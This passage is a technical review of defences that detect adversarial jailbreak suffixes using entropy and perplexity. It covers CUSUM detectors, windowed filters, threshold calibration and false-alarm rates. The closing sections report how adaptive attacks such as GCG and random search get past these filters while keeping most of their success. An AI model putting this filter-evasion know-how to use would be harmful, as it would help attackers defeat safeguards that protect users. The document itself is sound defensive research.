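The entropy sum was clearly better than the windows on both LLaMA-2 models. On Vicuna-7B its lead in F1 was only 0.001, and its AUROC was lower. Its F1 varied between the five parts, with standard deviations from 0.04 to 0.11, so the leads of about 0.03 on Vicuna-13B and Qwen2.5-7B could be due to chance. The comparison slightly favours the windows, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the best of five window lengths after seeing the held-out results.

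The entropy sum had an F1 of 0.82 on LLaMA-2-7B, but its false-alarm rate was high. About 20% of the prompts it flagged were ordinary. Together, these figures imply that it caught about 84% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the ordinary prompts. By the same calculation, the best window on that model, 15 tokens, caught about 83% of the attacks and flagged about 42% of the ordinary prompts. The entropy sum therefore roughly halved the false alarms at about the same detection rate, but a service still could not block a fifth of its ordinary prompts. The ordinary prompts in this test resembled attacks in perplexity, so the false-alarm rate may be lower on real traffic.

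### Where the alarms fall

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also recorded where each alarm fell on LLaMA-2-7B. They sorted the flagged prompts into four groups:

| Detector | Attack, alarm only before the suffix | Attack, alarm before and inside | Attack, alarm only inside | Ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy sum | 0% | 0% | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| 1-token window | 1.6% | 12.9% | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| 5-token window | 0.1% | 23.0% | 39.5% | 37.4% |
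| 10-token window | 0% | 36.1% | 24.0% | 39.9% |
| 15-token window | 0% | 27.6% | 38.7% | 33.7% |
| 20-token window | 0% | 37.9% | 17.0% | 45.1% |

The 79.6% is a share of all flagged prompts, including ordinary ones. In the flagged attacks, every alarm fell inside the suffix.

A high threshold makes this likely, because the sum usually takes more tokens to reach 43.9 than a short request contains. The count also puts the windows at a disadvantage. A 15-token window that covers one token of the request and 14 of the suffix goes into the "before and inside" group, although its position is nearly right. The 1-token window avoids this problem, and about 76% of the attacks it flagged had alarms only inside the suffix.

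An alarm inside the suffix also doesn't mean the estimated start is correct. The estimate depends on the last reset, which may have happened well before the suffix began. If the deviations in a 40-token request were independent and symmetric around 0, the last reset before the suffix would be about 20 tokens too early on average. If ordinary entropies were usually below the baseline, resets would be more frequent and the estimate better. Alshaalan and Rodrigues don't report how far the estimated starts were from the true ones, and in their conference slides they describe the last reset more cautiously, as a marker of where the drift began.

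A service that deletes text would need to know that error. Unlike a token labeller, the detector also doesn't estimate where the suffix ends, so the service would have to delete everything after the estimated start.

### Accumulated surprisal and accumulated entropy

The detector differs from a windowed perplexity filter in two ways: it uses entropy instead of surprisal, and it adds up deviations instead of averaging within windows. Alshaalan and Rodrigues separated the two on LLaMA-2-7B by testing all four combinations, with 1-token windows:

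| Method | Surprisal, F1 | Entropy, F1 | Surprisal, AUROC | Entropy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.874 | 0.818 | 0.918 | 0.878 |
| 1-token window | 0.734 | 0.699 | 0.783 | 0.706 |

Accumulation raised F1 by 0.12 for entropy, almost as much as for surprisal. Using entropy instead of surprisal lowered F1 both with and without accumulation. The detector's advantage over windowed perplexity therefore came from accumulation, and the detector would have done better on this model if it had accumulated surprisal instead of entropy.

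This weakens part of Alshaalan and Rodrigues's argument that sustained shifts in the model's uncertainty characterise suffixes better than perplexity does. Their results support looking for a sustained shift, but not preferring uncertainty to improbability. Fluent suffixes apparently still contain tokens that are somewhat less probable than those in ordinary text, which are too few or too mild to detect within a window but enough to detect with a running sum.

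They kept entropy because, they say, the system prompt provides a baseline for entropy but not for surprisal. They don't explain why. The pass that gives the entropy at each system-prompt token also gives that token's surprisal, so a program could calculate the same two medians for surprisal. There may be a good statistical reason to distrust a surprisal baseline, but the higher F1 suggests that surprisal is worth testing on the other five models. Surprisal also takes less compute, because it needs the probability of only one token at each position, while entropy needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary.

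### The effect of the slack

The choice of slack mattered more on some models than the choice between CUSUM and windows. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried three values and chose a new threshold for each:

| Model | Slack −0.5, F1 | Slack 0, F1 | Slack 0.5, F1 | Best window, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
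| Vicuna-13B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A slack of 0.5 did worst and scored below the best window on both Vicuna models. A slack of −0.5, which adds half a unit at every token, did best on every model. Alshaalan and Rodrigues report it only as a variant because standard CUSUM doesn't allow a negative slack.

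Under textbook conditions the ranking would often be the reverse. With independent, normally distributed deviations, a slack of 0 and a threshold of 43.9 give one false alarm in about 2,000 tokens. A slack of 0.5 reaches the same rate with a threshold of only 5.8. A standard approximation then gives these average delays:

| Rise in mean deviation | Delay with slack 0 | Delay with slack 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
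| 0.2 | 210 tokens | 330 tokens |
| 1 | 45 tokens | 12 tokens |
| 2 | 22 tokens | 4 tokens |

Under the textbook assumptions, a slack of 0 is better only for very small shifts, which would take longer to detect than most suffixes last. The benchmark gave the opposite result, which shows that these assumptions fit token entropies poorly.

One possible explanation is that the baseline is too high. Lowering the slack by 0.5 is equivalent to lowering the baseline by half of $\hat\sigma$, or 0.37 nats in the earlier example. If user messages have lower entropy than the system prompt on the Vicuna models, the sum will keep resetting, and a negative slack corrects this. If so, the large changes on those models also show how much a poor baseline can hurt, and it would probably hurt more with a fixed threshold.

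Prompt length is another possible explanation. With a negative slack, the sum tends to rise with every token, so longer prompts score higher even without a change in entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the prompts on perplexity but report no matching on length. If the attacks were longer on average, because each has a suffix added to a request, a negative slack would raise their scores for length alone. Comparing the results with those of a filter that uses only length would show how much this contributed.

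The slack also affects the estimated start. With a slack of −0.5, the alarm in the seven-token example comes at token 5 instead of 7. The extra half unit keeps the sum above 0 at token 3, so the last reset is now at token 1 and the estimated start moves from token 4 to token 2.

### Attack families left out of the tuning

In the main test, the prompts used to choose the threshold included all five attack families. An operator has to set it without knowing the next attack. To imitate this, Alshaalan and Rodrigues left out one family at a time, chose the threshold on the others and tested it on the missing family together with the ordinary prompts. They did this with pools of three, four and five families and averaged F1 over the six models and the omitted families:

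| Families in the pool | Entropy sum, slack 0 | Entropy sum, slack −0.5 | Best window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The advantage over windows disappears at a slack of 0, the setting used for the main results. It returns at a slack of −0.5, but the difference is about 0.02, which is smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.15 across models and families for the entropy sum.

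These scores are much lower than the main test's 0.77 to 0.85, largely because attacks make up a smaller share of the prompts. Each test has only 100 to 312 attacks but still 1,012 ordinary prompts. If the detector still caught 84% of attacks and flagged 22% of ordinary prompts, the rates estimated above for LLaMA-2-7B, F1 would fall from 0.82 to 0.57 on a test with 200 attacks.

For each model and omitted family, Alshaalan and Rodrigues also chose the window length that gave the best result on that family. An operator can't do this for an attack that has not appeared yet, so a filter with one fixed length would probably score lower.

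The AUROC results show the effect of this choice. Neither detector has trained parts and AUROC uses no threshold, so leaving a family out of the tuning cannot change how well either detector ranks that family's prompts. The best windows averaged 0.87 to 0.89, practically the same as the 0.87 to 0.90 of the entropy sum at a slack of −0.5. These results suggest that the entropy sum is a good single setting for several kinds of attack, but that some window does about as well for most individual kinds.

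### Ordinary prompts with higher perplexity

Some services receive many prompts with high perplexity, such as technical text or questions in several languages. Alshaalan and Rodrigues imitated this by choosing ordinary prompts to match two or three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks. They kept the attacks the same and averaged the results over the six models, with a slack of 0:

| Perplexity target | Entropy sum, F1 | Best window, F1 | Entropy sum, AUROC | Best window, AUROC |
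|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the attacks | 0.814 | 0.773 | 0.870 | 0.833 |
| 2 times | 0.822 | 0.751 | 0.880 | 0.815 |
| 3 times | 0.822 | 0.744 | 0.884 | 0.804 |

The windows performed worse as ordinary prompts became less predictable, while the entropy sum performed about the same. A smaller study on LLaMA-2-7B, with 724 attacks from three families, found a bigger difference between the two methods. When ordinary prompts had three times the perplexity, the AUROC of 15-token windows fell to 0.67, and the threshold with the best F1 flagged 99% of ordinary prompts. The entropy sum had an AUROC of 0.90 and flagged 18% of ordinary prompts.

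Alshaalan and Rodrigues explain that ordinary text can be hard to predict throughout without its entropy changing partway. This explains why the entropy sum would do no worse on high-perplexity prompts, but less clearly why its false-alarm rate fell from 29% to 18% in the smaller study. Prompt length may again be part of the reason. Alon and Kamfonas found that very short prompts often have the highest perplexities, so selecting for high perplexity may also have selected shorter prompts, which give the sum fewer tokens over which to grow.

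Both studies used a new threshold for each set of prompts. The results therefore show that the entropy sum can still separate attacks from unusual traffic after recalibration, but not what happens when traffic changes and the threshold stays the same.

### Comparison with a detector that reads the answer

*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu et al., 2025) found that attacks also raise entropy at the first token of the model's answer, where an ordinary prompt usually leaves one or two likely choices and an attack leaves more. The paper's detector, SPD, takes the negative log probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five answer positions and passes these 250 values to a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples.

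On Llama 2, SPD caught 99.75% of GCG attacks and all attacks from AutoDAN, the genetic-algorithm method. It flagged at most 0.25% of the prompts in either of two collections of ordinary prompts. On Vicuna, it caught 99% of GCG attacks and 95.75% of AutoDAN attacks, but flagged about 12% of ordinary prompts. The Vicuna version wrongly flagged 67.6% of programming prompts when its training data contained none, and 8.6% after it was trained on 200 of them.

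The need for examples is a bigger problem with new attacks. On Vicuna, a version trained only on GCG caught 98% of GCG attacks and none of the AutoDAN attacks. Training only on AutoDAN had the opposite result. A version trained on both caught more than 95% of each. Retraining takes seconds, but the operator first has to know about the attack. The entropy sum needs examples only to set its threshold, so a new family of attacks can weaken it but is unlikely to make it fail this completely.

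Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared the entropy sum with SPD on LLaMA-2-7B. On their own earlier dataset, the entropy sum had an F1 of 0.82 and SPD had 0.78, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. On the attack data released with SPD, the entropy sum had an F1 of 0.98 and SPD had 0.90. They call this a supporting comparison and leave a full one to future work.

The second result is not decisive. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the entropy threshold on half of the SPD data but used SPD itself as released. Candogan and colleagues report an F1 of 0.99 for SPD on Llama 2, and the reason for the lower figure here is unclear. The data may also suit a running sum, because the AutoDAN attacks are long role-playing instructions and many of the ordinary prompts are one-line questions. Length alone could separate a large share of them.

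SPD cannot locate a suffix because it uses only the answer. The method in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer et al., 2026) has the same limitation, since it measures uncertainty over ten newly generated tokens of the answer. However, SPD can catch attacks that have no suffix. On Vicuna, it caught 79% of prompts that another language model had rewritten to get a harmful answer and 84% of prompts based on persuasion. Alshaalan and Rodrigues designed and tested their detector only for suffixes at the end of a user's message, and leave hostile text at the beginning of a prompt or inside retrieved documents to future work.

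## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

The operator of a filter has to choose the score at which the service acts on a prompt. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary prompts. When attacks are rare, a false-alarm rate of 1% can mean more than a hundred false alarms for every real attack.

### Rules for choosing a threshold

The simplest rule sets the threshold at the highest score among a set of reference prompts, so that the filter flags none of them. Jain and colleagues did this with AdvBench requests, and *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) did the same with its original prompts. If new prompts come from the same source as $n$ reference prompts, on average one in $n+1$ will score higher than all of them. AdvBench has about 500 requests, so the false-alarm rate on similar prompts would be about 0.2%. The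 rate averaged 6% to 9% on everyday instructions, which AdvBench represents poorly.

If the threshold is the highest score among a reference set of ordinary prompts, adding prompts to the set can raise it but never lower it, which can only weaken the filter. NVIDIA's rule, for example, scores a prompt by dividing its length by its perplexity. Three quarters of the ordinary prompts scored below 18.78, and half of the jailbreaks scored above 47.32. But one ordinary prompt scored 3,418.62, so a threshold set at the ordinary maximum would miss every jailbreak, the highest of which scored 1,380.55.

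A quantile is much less sensitive to single prompts. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko and colleagues scored 10 million eight-token windows of natural text and chose the threshold that accepts 99.9% of them. About 10,000 windows lie above it, so a few unusual ones hardly change it. This method needs no examples of attacks, but it assumes that the natural text resembles what users send. If users start sending other kinds of text, the false-alarm rate at that threshold changes without warning.

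Choosing the threshold with the best F1 requires labelled attacks, and the result depends on the proportion of attacks in the test set. If a higher score always makes an attack more likely, the best threshold flags every prompt whose probability of being an attack exceeds half the best F1. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested equal numbers of attacks and ordinary prompts, and their entropy sum had an F1 of 0.82 on LLaMA-2-7B, so the threshold lies roughly where a prompt has a 41% chance of being an attack. On a service where one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a prompt with the same score would have about a 1 in 14,000 chance of being one.

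NVIDIA set its thresholds using only attacks. Its threshold for prefix and suffix perplexity is the second-lowest value among 50 GCG prompts, so about 4% of new GCG prompts from the same source would fall below it. For the length rule, NVIDIA used the jailbreaks' average score, 89.79. A few very high scores pull this average far above the median of 47.32, so the rule misses most jailbreaks. Neither choice limits false alarms, and both depend on future attacks resembling the collected ones.

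With a fixed false-alarm budget, the operator decides what share of ordinary prompts the filter may flag and sets the threshold to match. The calculation is the same as for a quantile, but it uses scores from whole prompts like those the service receives. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports a test with a budget of 1% on harmless emails. The filter caught 75% of the unreadable attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the attacks from two methods that produce readable text.

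That evaluation used 1,000 spam messages as its ordinary emails, so about ten of them determined the threshold. A filter tuned on spam could have a very different false-alarm rate on invoices or personal letters. The false-alarm budget also holds only while the traffic stays the same, and meeting it doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch adversarial suffixes.

No threshold helps if attacks and ordinary prompts have similar scores. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, tried five thresholds for a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of attacks in fluent language. The detector flagged none of them at any threshold, including the 346 in which the attack succeeded.

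### When attacks are rare

Precision depends on how common attacks are. If a fraction $\pi$ of prompts are attacks, the detector catches a fraction $r$ of them and it flags a fraction $f$ of ordinary prompts, then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Consider a service that receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and a detector that catches 95 of them:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Precision |
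|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 90% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a reviewer would read about 105 harmless prompts for each attack caught. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 95 would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%. When attacks are this rare, it is usually better to accept fewer detections in exchange for fewer false alarms.

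In the Gemini evaluation, the perplexity filter with 20-token windows caught 81.0% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 90.5% at 0.5%. At those rates, the looser threshold would catch nine or ten more attacks on the service above and cause about 4,000 more false alarms, or roughly 420 for each extra attack caught. The two detection rates match 17 and 19 out of 21, so the test may have included as few as 21 attacks, and the true ratio could be quite different.

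A threshold tuned on a balanced test does far worse. In such a test on LLaMA-2-7B, about 80% of the prompts flagged by the entropy sum were attacks. On this service, the detection and false-alarm rates estimated earlier, 84% and 22%, would give 84 detections and 220,000 false alarms. The same detector's precision would fall from about 80% to 0.04%.

The true share of attacks is hard to know. In a separate test meant to resemble a live service, Alshaalan and Rodrigues used 724 attacks among 17,297 prompts, or 4.2%. They based this share on logs in which 3% to 10% of inputs were toxic or unsafe. At 4.2%, a detector with 95% detection and 1% false alarms would have 81% precision. But most toxic inputs are probably offensive messages or harmful requests without an optimised suffix, so the share that this detector could catch is probably much lower. An operator should calculate precision for several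 plausible shares.

A detector with a good AUROC can have the same problem. OpenAI documents a safety check that uses a language model to judge conversations, and reports results for several models on 4,000 conversations, half of them positive cases. The default model had an AUROC of 0.928 and a precision of 96.8% at 90% recall. Because the test was balanced, that precision means the model flagged about 3% of the negative cases. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its recall was 0. This is probably because the model gave its highest score to more than 1% of the negative cases, so any threshold that flagged a positive case would also flag those negatives. For a filter, recall at a low false-alarm rate is therefore more useful than AUROC.

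### Many windows in one prompt

Boreiko and colleagues set their threshold to accept 99.9% of windows, but users send whole prompts. A prompt of $T$ tokens has $T-7$ overlapping windows. If they were independent, the chance of a false alarm would be:

$$1 - 0.999^{\,T-7}$$

A 30-token prompt has 23 windows and would have a 2.3% chance of being flagged, while a 2,000-token document has 1,993 windows and would have an 86% chance.

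These figures are too high because neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens. In the earlier worked example, an unusual first name and surname created three unseen pairs in a row, enough to flag a window. Five consecutive windows contain all three pairs, so one name accounts for five flagged windows. If false alarms typically come in runs of five, there are only a fifth as many separate occasions for a flag:

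| Prompt length in tokens | Windows | Chance of a flag, independent windows | Chance of a flag, runs of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 193 | 18% | 3.8% |
| 2,000 | 1,993 | 86% | 33% |

Boreiko and colleagues also tested the filter on 27,630 whole prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. Each prompt had at least 16 tokens, and the collection's average is 30 tokens. The filter accepted 99.9% of the prompts, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, compared with 2.3% for independent windows.

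Overlap alone is unlikely to explain this. If Alpaca's windows exceeded the threshold as often as the reference text's windows, a rate of 0.1% per prompt would mean that nearly every window in each flagged prompt exceeded it. Alpaca's text is probably also more regular than the reference text. Boreiko and colleagues used a cleaned version of Alpaca, while their reference text includes program code, Reddit posts and scientific papers.

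The Alpaca result is good evidence of the false-alarm rate on short English instructions but not on long documents, where the detector could wrongly flag anywhere from a fraction of a percent to most of them. A stricter threshold for single windows is hard to set precisely because very few reference windows would exceed it. If windows were independent, keeping the false-alarm rate for 2,000-token documents at 0.1% would require a threshold exceeded by only one window in 2 million, or five of the 10 million reference windows.

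Working with whole documents from the start is easier. The program records the highest window score in each document, and the operator sets the threshold at the 99.9% quantile of those maxima, separately for short and long texts. This automatically accounts for the overlap between windows. Long texts get a higher threshold, so a mildly improbable suffix is harder to catch in a long document than in a short message.

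### Which languages the bigram filter rejects

Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests, without adversarial suffixes, into 12 languages and counted how many the bigram filter rejected. They grouped the languages by how much words change form, for example through case endings.

| Language | Morphology, as grouped in the paper | Script | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (original) | | Latin | 0.3% |
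| Finnish | Hard | Latin | 68.7% |
| Hungarian | Hard | Latin | 60.3% |
| Polish | Hard | Latin | 52.3% |
| Czech | Hard | Latin | 51.7% |
| French | Simple | Latin | 37.7% |
| German | Simple | Latin | 29.0% |
| Spanish | Simple | Latin | 26.3% |
| Turkish | Hard | Latin | 17.3% |
| Russian | Hard | Cyrillic | 1.0% |
| Japanese | Simple | Japanese | 0.3% |
| Korean | Simple | Korean | 0.0% |
| Chinese | Simple | Chinese | 0.0% |

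With the same threshold, the filter rejected one English request in 300 and more than two thirds of the Finnish ones. This difference is too large to be due to chance. However, the requests are harmful and translated, so the rates on ordinary messages from native speakers could differ.

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that the filter generalises well on average, but less well to languages with complex morphology. But a filter that rejects a quarter or more of German, Spanish and French requests would be unusable in those languages. Morphology explains only part of the pattern, since Russian and Turkish are in the "hard" group but have lower rejection rates than French. Script fits the pattern better, because the filter rejected 17% to 69% of requests in each Latin-script language except English, and at most 1% in each language written in another script.

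The paper does not test what causes these false alarms, but the filter's design suggests some explanations. Its counts come from text that is officially English only, and it uses LLaMA-2's tokeniser, which works best on English. The tokeniser probably splits many Finnish or French words into fragments that also occur in English. These fragments are common in the counted text, but in different combinations, so the unseen pairs raise the score especially sharply and such words can easily exceed the threshold. Complex morphology would make this worse by producing more word forms and therefore more unusual pairs.

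The opposite effect probably helps text in other scripts. Its tokens are rarer in English-only data, so an unseen pair adds a smaller penalty. The tokeniser also splits characters missing from its vocabulary into bytes. Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues note in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) that the later bytes of a rare character are often easy to predict, which lowers perplexity per token.

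If this explanation is right, the filter may give low scores to almost anything in Chinese script, so the 0% for Chinese doesn't show that it can distinguish normal Chinese from nonsense. An operator therefore has to measure both detection and false alarms separately for each language.

Boreiko and colleagues recommend using reference text with a better balance of languages, and a tokeniser suited to each language. Until a filter has both, its overall false-alarm rate depends mainly on which languages its users write in. If 90% of prompts were English and 10% German, the rates above would give an overall rate of 3.2%, and German prompts would account for more than 90% of the false alarms.

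### Code, web addresses and other unusual text

Even within English, normal scores depend on the kind of text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), a study of attacks on systems that answer from retrieved documents, measured the perplexity of clean passages with Llama-2-7B. The average was 13.3 for passages from HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 20.1 for passages from FiQA, a set of financial questions, with a standard deviation of 13.9 for FiQA. A threshold that suits HotpotQA could flag a large share of the clean passages in FiQA.

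Measured false-alarm rates for code, web addresses, misspellings and pasted data are harder to find. NVIDIA and the Gemini evaluation both warn about code but give no rates. The misspelt film review shows how much one typing error can matter, but not how often users make such errors.

We can calculate a lower limit on the average perplexity of random identifiers. Suppose a user pastes an access key made of random upper- and lowercase letters and digits. There are 62 possible characters, so even a perfect model assigns each one a probability of 1/62, which corresponds to a surprisal of 4.13 nats. If each token covers two characters, the average is 8.25 nats per token and the perplexity is 3,844. That is higher than the perplexity of 2,981 for the invented suffix in the earlier example of windows.

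Deleting keys and web addresses before scoring would prevent these false alarms, but it would also leave part of the prompt unchecked. It is safer to keep them in the calibration data and measure how much they raise the threshold. If the higher threshold makes the filter miss known suffixes, prompts containing keys or web addresses need a different check.

### Calibrating on a service's own traffic

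An operator can set the threshold based on how many false alarms the service can handle. If the service receives a million prompts a day and reviewers can read 200 flagged ones, it can flag at most 0.02% of prompts. If a flag only triggers a second check that takes little compute, it can flag a much larger share.

The operator next draws a random sample of prompts over several weeks, in exactly the form the filter receives them. This includes pasted documents and very short replies, which public test sets often leave out. The operator then splits the sample by language, type of text (such as conversation, code or documents) and length, because the false alarms allowed by an overall budget can otherwise fall almost entirely on one group. If 2% of prompts are in Finnish, a filter could reject half of them and still have an overall false-alarm rate of about 1%.

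For each group, the program scores every prompt and sets the threshold at the quantile that matches the budget. Before the threshold is final, someone should read the highest-scoring prompts to learn what causes the false alarms and to remove any real attacks, which would push the threshold up. The effect is small if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, but during a wave of attacks the top 0.1% could all be attacks.

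The operator should then test the threshold on prompts that played no part in choosing it, preferably from a later week. A low false-alarm rate takes a large sample to confirm. If the filter flags exactly 0.1% of the test sample, the 95% range for the true rate is:

| Ordinary prompts tested | Prompts flagged | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
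| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

An operator may have only a few hundred prompts in a rare language, too few to set a threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate. The operator can collect prompts for longer, accept a higher rate for that language, or group it with another whose scores look similar.

A filter with few false alarms is of little use if it misses attacks, so the operator should add known suffixes to sampled prompts from each group and measure how many the filter catches. In some groups, the threshold that keeps false alarms within the limit may miss nearly all of the suffixes. Those groups need another defence.

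Alshaalan and Rodrigues advise periodic recalibration and checks of false alarms by language and subject. Operators should run a check after they change the scoring model or tokeniser, launch in another country or let users upload files, and whenever the share of flagged prompts changes suddenly within any group. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also suggest thresholds that adapt automatically to ordinary traffic. This would save work, but if attacks get into the traffic used to set the threshold, it will rise until the filter accepts many of them. A person should look at a sample of the newly flagged prompts before approving a higher threshold.

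## Testing against fluent suffixes and attackers who know the filter

A high detection rate on GCG suffixes shows that a filter works against attackers who don't account for it. In an adapted attack, the attacker knows about the filter and searches for a suffix that passes it and still gets a harmful answer. A filter that stops nearly every unadapted attack may stop very few adapted ones.

An ordinary test generates suffixes with a search that ignores the filter, then measures what share of them pass. But an attacker needs only one suffix per request that both passes the filter and works. A 32,000-token vocabulary allows about $10^{90}$ different 20-token suffixes. If only one in $10^{40}$ of them both passed and worked, about $10^{50}$ usable suffixes would remain, yet a test on a few hundred GCG suffixes could easily include none. Whether an attacker can find one depends on the search,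 so a useful test has to include a search that takes the filter into account.

Detectors of manipulated images have already failed this kind of test. Jain and colleagues note that researchers broke them both with full access to the detection model and without access to its weights. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar weakness in defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Attacks from a fixed set rarely succeeded against several of these defences, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded up to 50% of the time. The 50% comes from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the rate on all cases would probably be lower. The defences tested were also not suffix filters.

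### Attacks that were already fluent

Some attacks produce fairly probable text without being adapted to a filter. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* tests three of them. Boreiko and colleagues ran each against ten models, using 300 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They then applied the bigram filter at its usual threshold of 99.9% acceptance.

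| Attack | What it changes | Average success without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | Adds a suffix | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| PAIR | Rewrites the request | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| AutoDAN (genetic algorithm) | Adds text before the request | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The same filter stopped almost every unadapted attack from GCG and random search, but only about one in eight of the BEAST suffixes and about a quarter of the AutoDAN prompts that had worked. The ones it stopped show that fluent attacks can still contain improbable stretches.

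PAIR uses one language model to rewrite a request until another model complies. It appends no suffix, so its result shows the filter's limited scope rather than a failure to detect suffixes. The small fall in the table is mostly due to rounding. The results for individual models average 0.135 without the filter and 0.134 with it, a difference of about three attempts in 3,000.

These attacks were also weak. BEAST failed on about 90% of requests before any filtering, mainly because the models refused. A test using only BEAST would show a low attack success rate with the filter in place, and a reader could easily credit the filter for it.

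### The 2023 test with low-perplexity suffixes

Jain and colleagues tested their perplexity filters against an attacker who knew about them. They used GCG to search for suffixes that were both effective and probable, and increased the emphasis on low perplexity step by step. They measured success on 100 AdvBench requests.

The attack's success rate dropped quickly as the emphasis increased, and eventually fell below the rate for the same requests with no suffix. At the last setting before the attack became ineffective, almost all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the filter with 10-token windows. The success rate was already about the same as without a suffix, so the suffixes had lost most of their effect by the time some of them could pass the windowed filter.

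In a further test with three suffix lengths, 17% to 32% of the prompts passed the windowed filter, depending on the length, and 32% to 52% of the attacks succeeded before filtering. If passing and succeeding were independent, at most about 17% of attempts (32% × 52%) would have done both.

Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter worked even against an attacker who knew everything about it, given the search methods of the time. They noted that an attacker working with images can change many pixels by tiny amounts, and so could probably fool the model and evade a detector easily. Text can't be adjusted so finely, because a search can only replace one token with another. They left open whether someone would develop a better search.

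### Adapted attacks in 2025

Two years later, Boreiko and colleagues adapted all five attacks to their bigram filter. The table gives the success rates of the two strongest attacks on each model, first without a filter and then adapted, with the filter in place.

| Model | GCG, no filter | GCG, adapted | Random search, no filter | Random search, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
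| Llama-2-13B | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Starling-7B | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

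Random search that was not adapted to the filter never succeeded against it, but the adapted version had an average success rate of 0.82. Nearly all of the protection measured in the first test therefore depended on the attack not being adapted to the filter.

The remaining protection was greatest on Llama-2-7B, where random search lost 0.19, and almost zero on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B. Gemma-7B was the hardest model to attack, but it was about as hard without the filter.

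The adapted versions of BEAST, PAIR and AutoDAN averaged only 0.10, 0.13 and 0.19. The biggest threat to the filter was therefore an unreadable attack adapted just enough to pass, rather than one designed for fluency. A defender who tests only unadapted GCG and naturally fluent attacks will miss this threat.

### Why the two results differ

Jain and colleagues found that GCG became ineffective when its suffixes had to have low perplexity, but in Boreiko and colleagues' test, an adapted version of GCG kept about 85% of its success. Differences in the models, the search or the threshold could each explain the conflicting results.

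Differences between the models are the least likely explanation for the papers' different results. Jain and colleagues attacked open models from 2023 with little safety training. Boreiko and colleagues included models with much more safety training and gave all ten a system prompt with safety instructions, which should have made attacks harder. Both papers tested Vicuna, though in different versions, and adapted GCG still succeeded on 60% of requests to Vicuna-13B.

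The search method explains part of the difference in results. Random search was far stronger than GCG, and Jain and colleagues didn't test it. But adapted GCG also did well in 2025. A longer search doesn't explain this, because both groups normally ran GCG for 500 steps with 20-token suffixes. The groups adapted GCG in different ways, which could have had a large effect.

The clearest difference was in the thresholds. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter flagged ordinary prompts about 90 times as often as the bigram filter, so a suffix had to resemble ordinary text much more closely to pass. Running the 2025 attacks on the same models, against filters set to each false-alarm rate, would show how much of the difference in results came from the threshold.

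### Success at stricter thresholds

Boreiko and colleagues tested part of this by tightening the bigram filter. They attacked Llama-2-7B with adapted random search on the first 50 HarmBench requests and repeated the test three times. At 95% acceptance, the attack could hardly exceed a 25% success rate. It succeeded on 62% of the same requests at 99.9% acceptance and on 90% without a filter.

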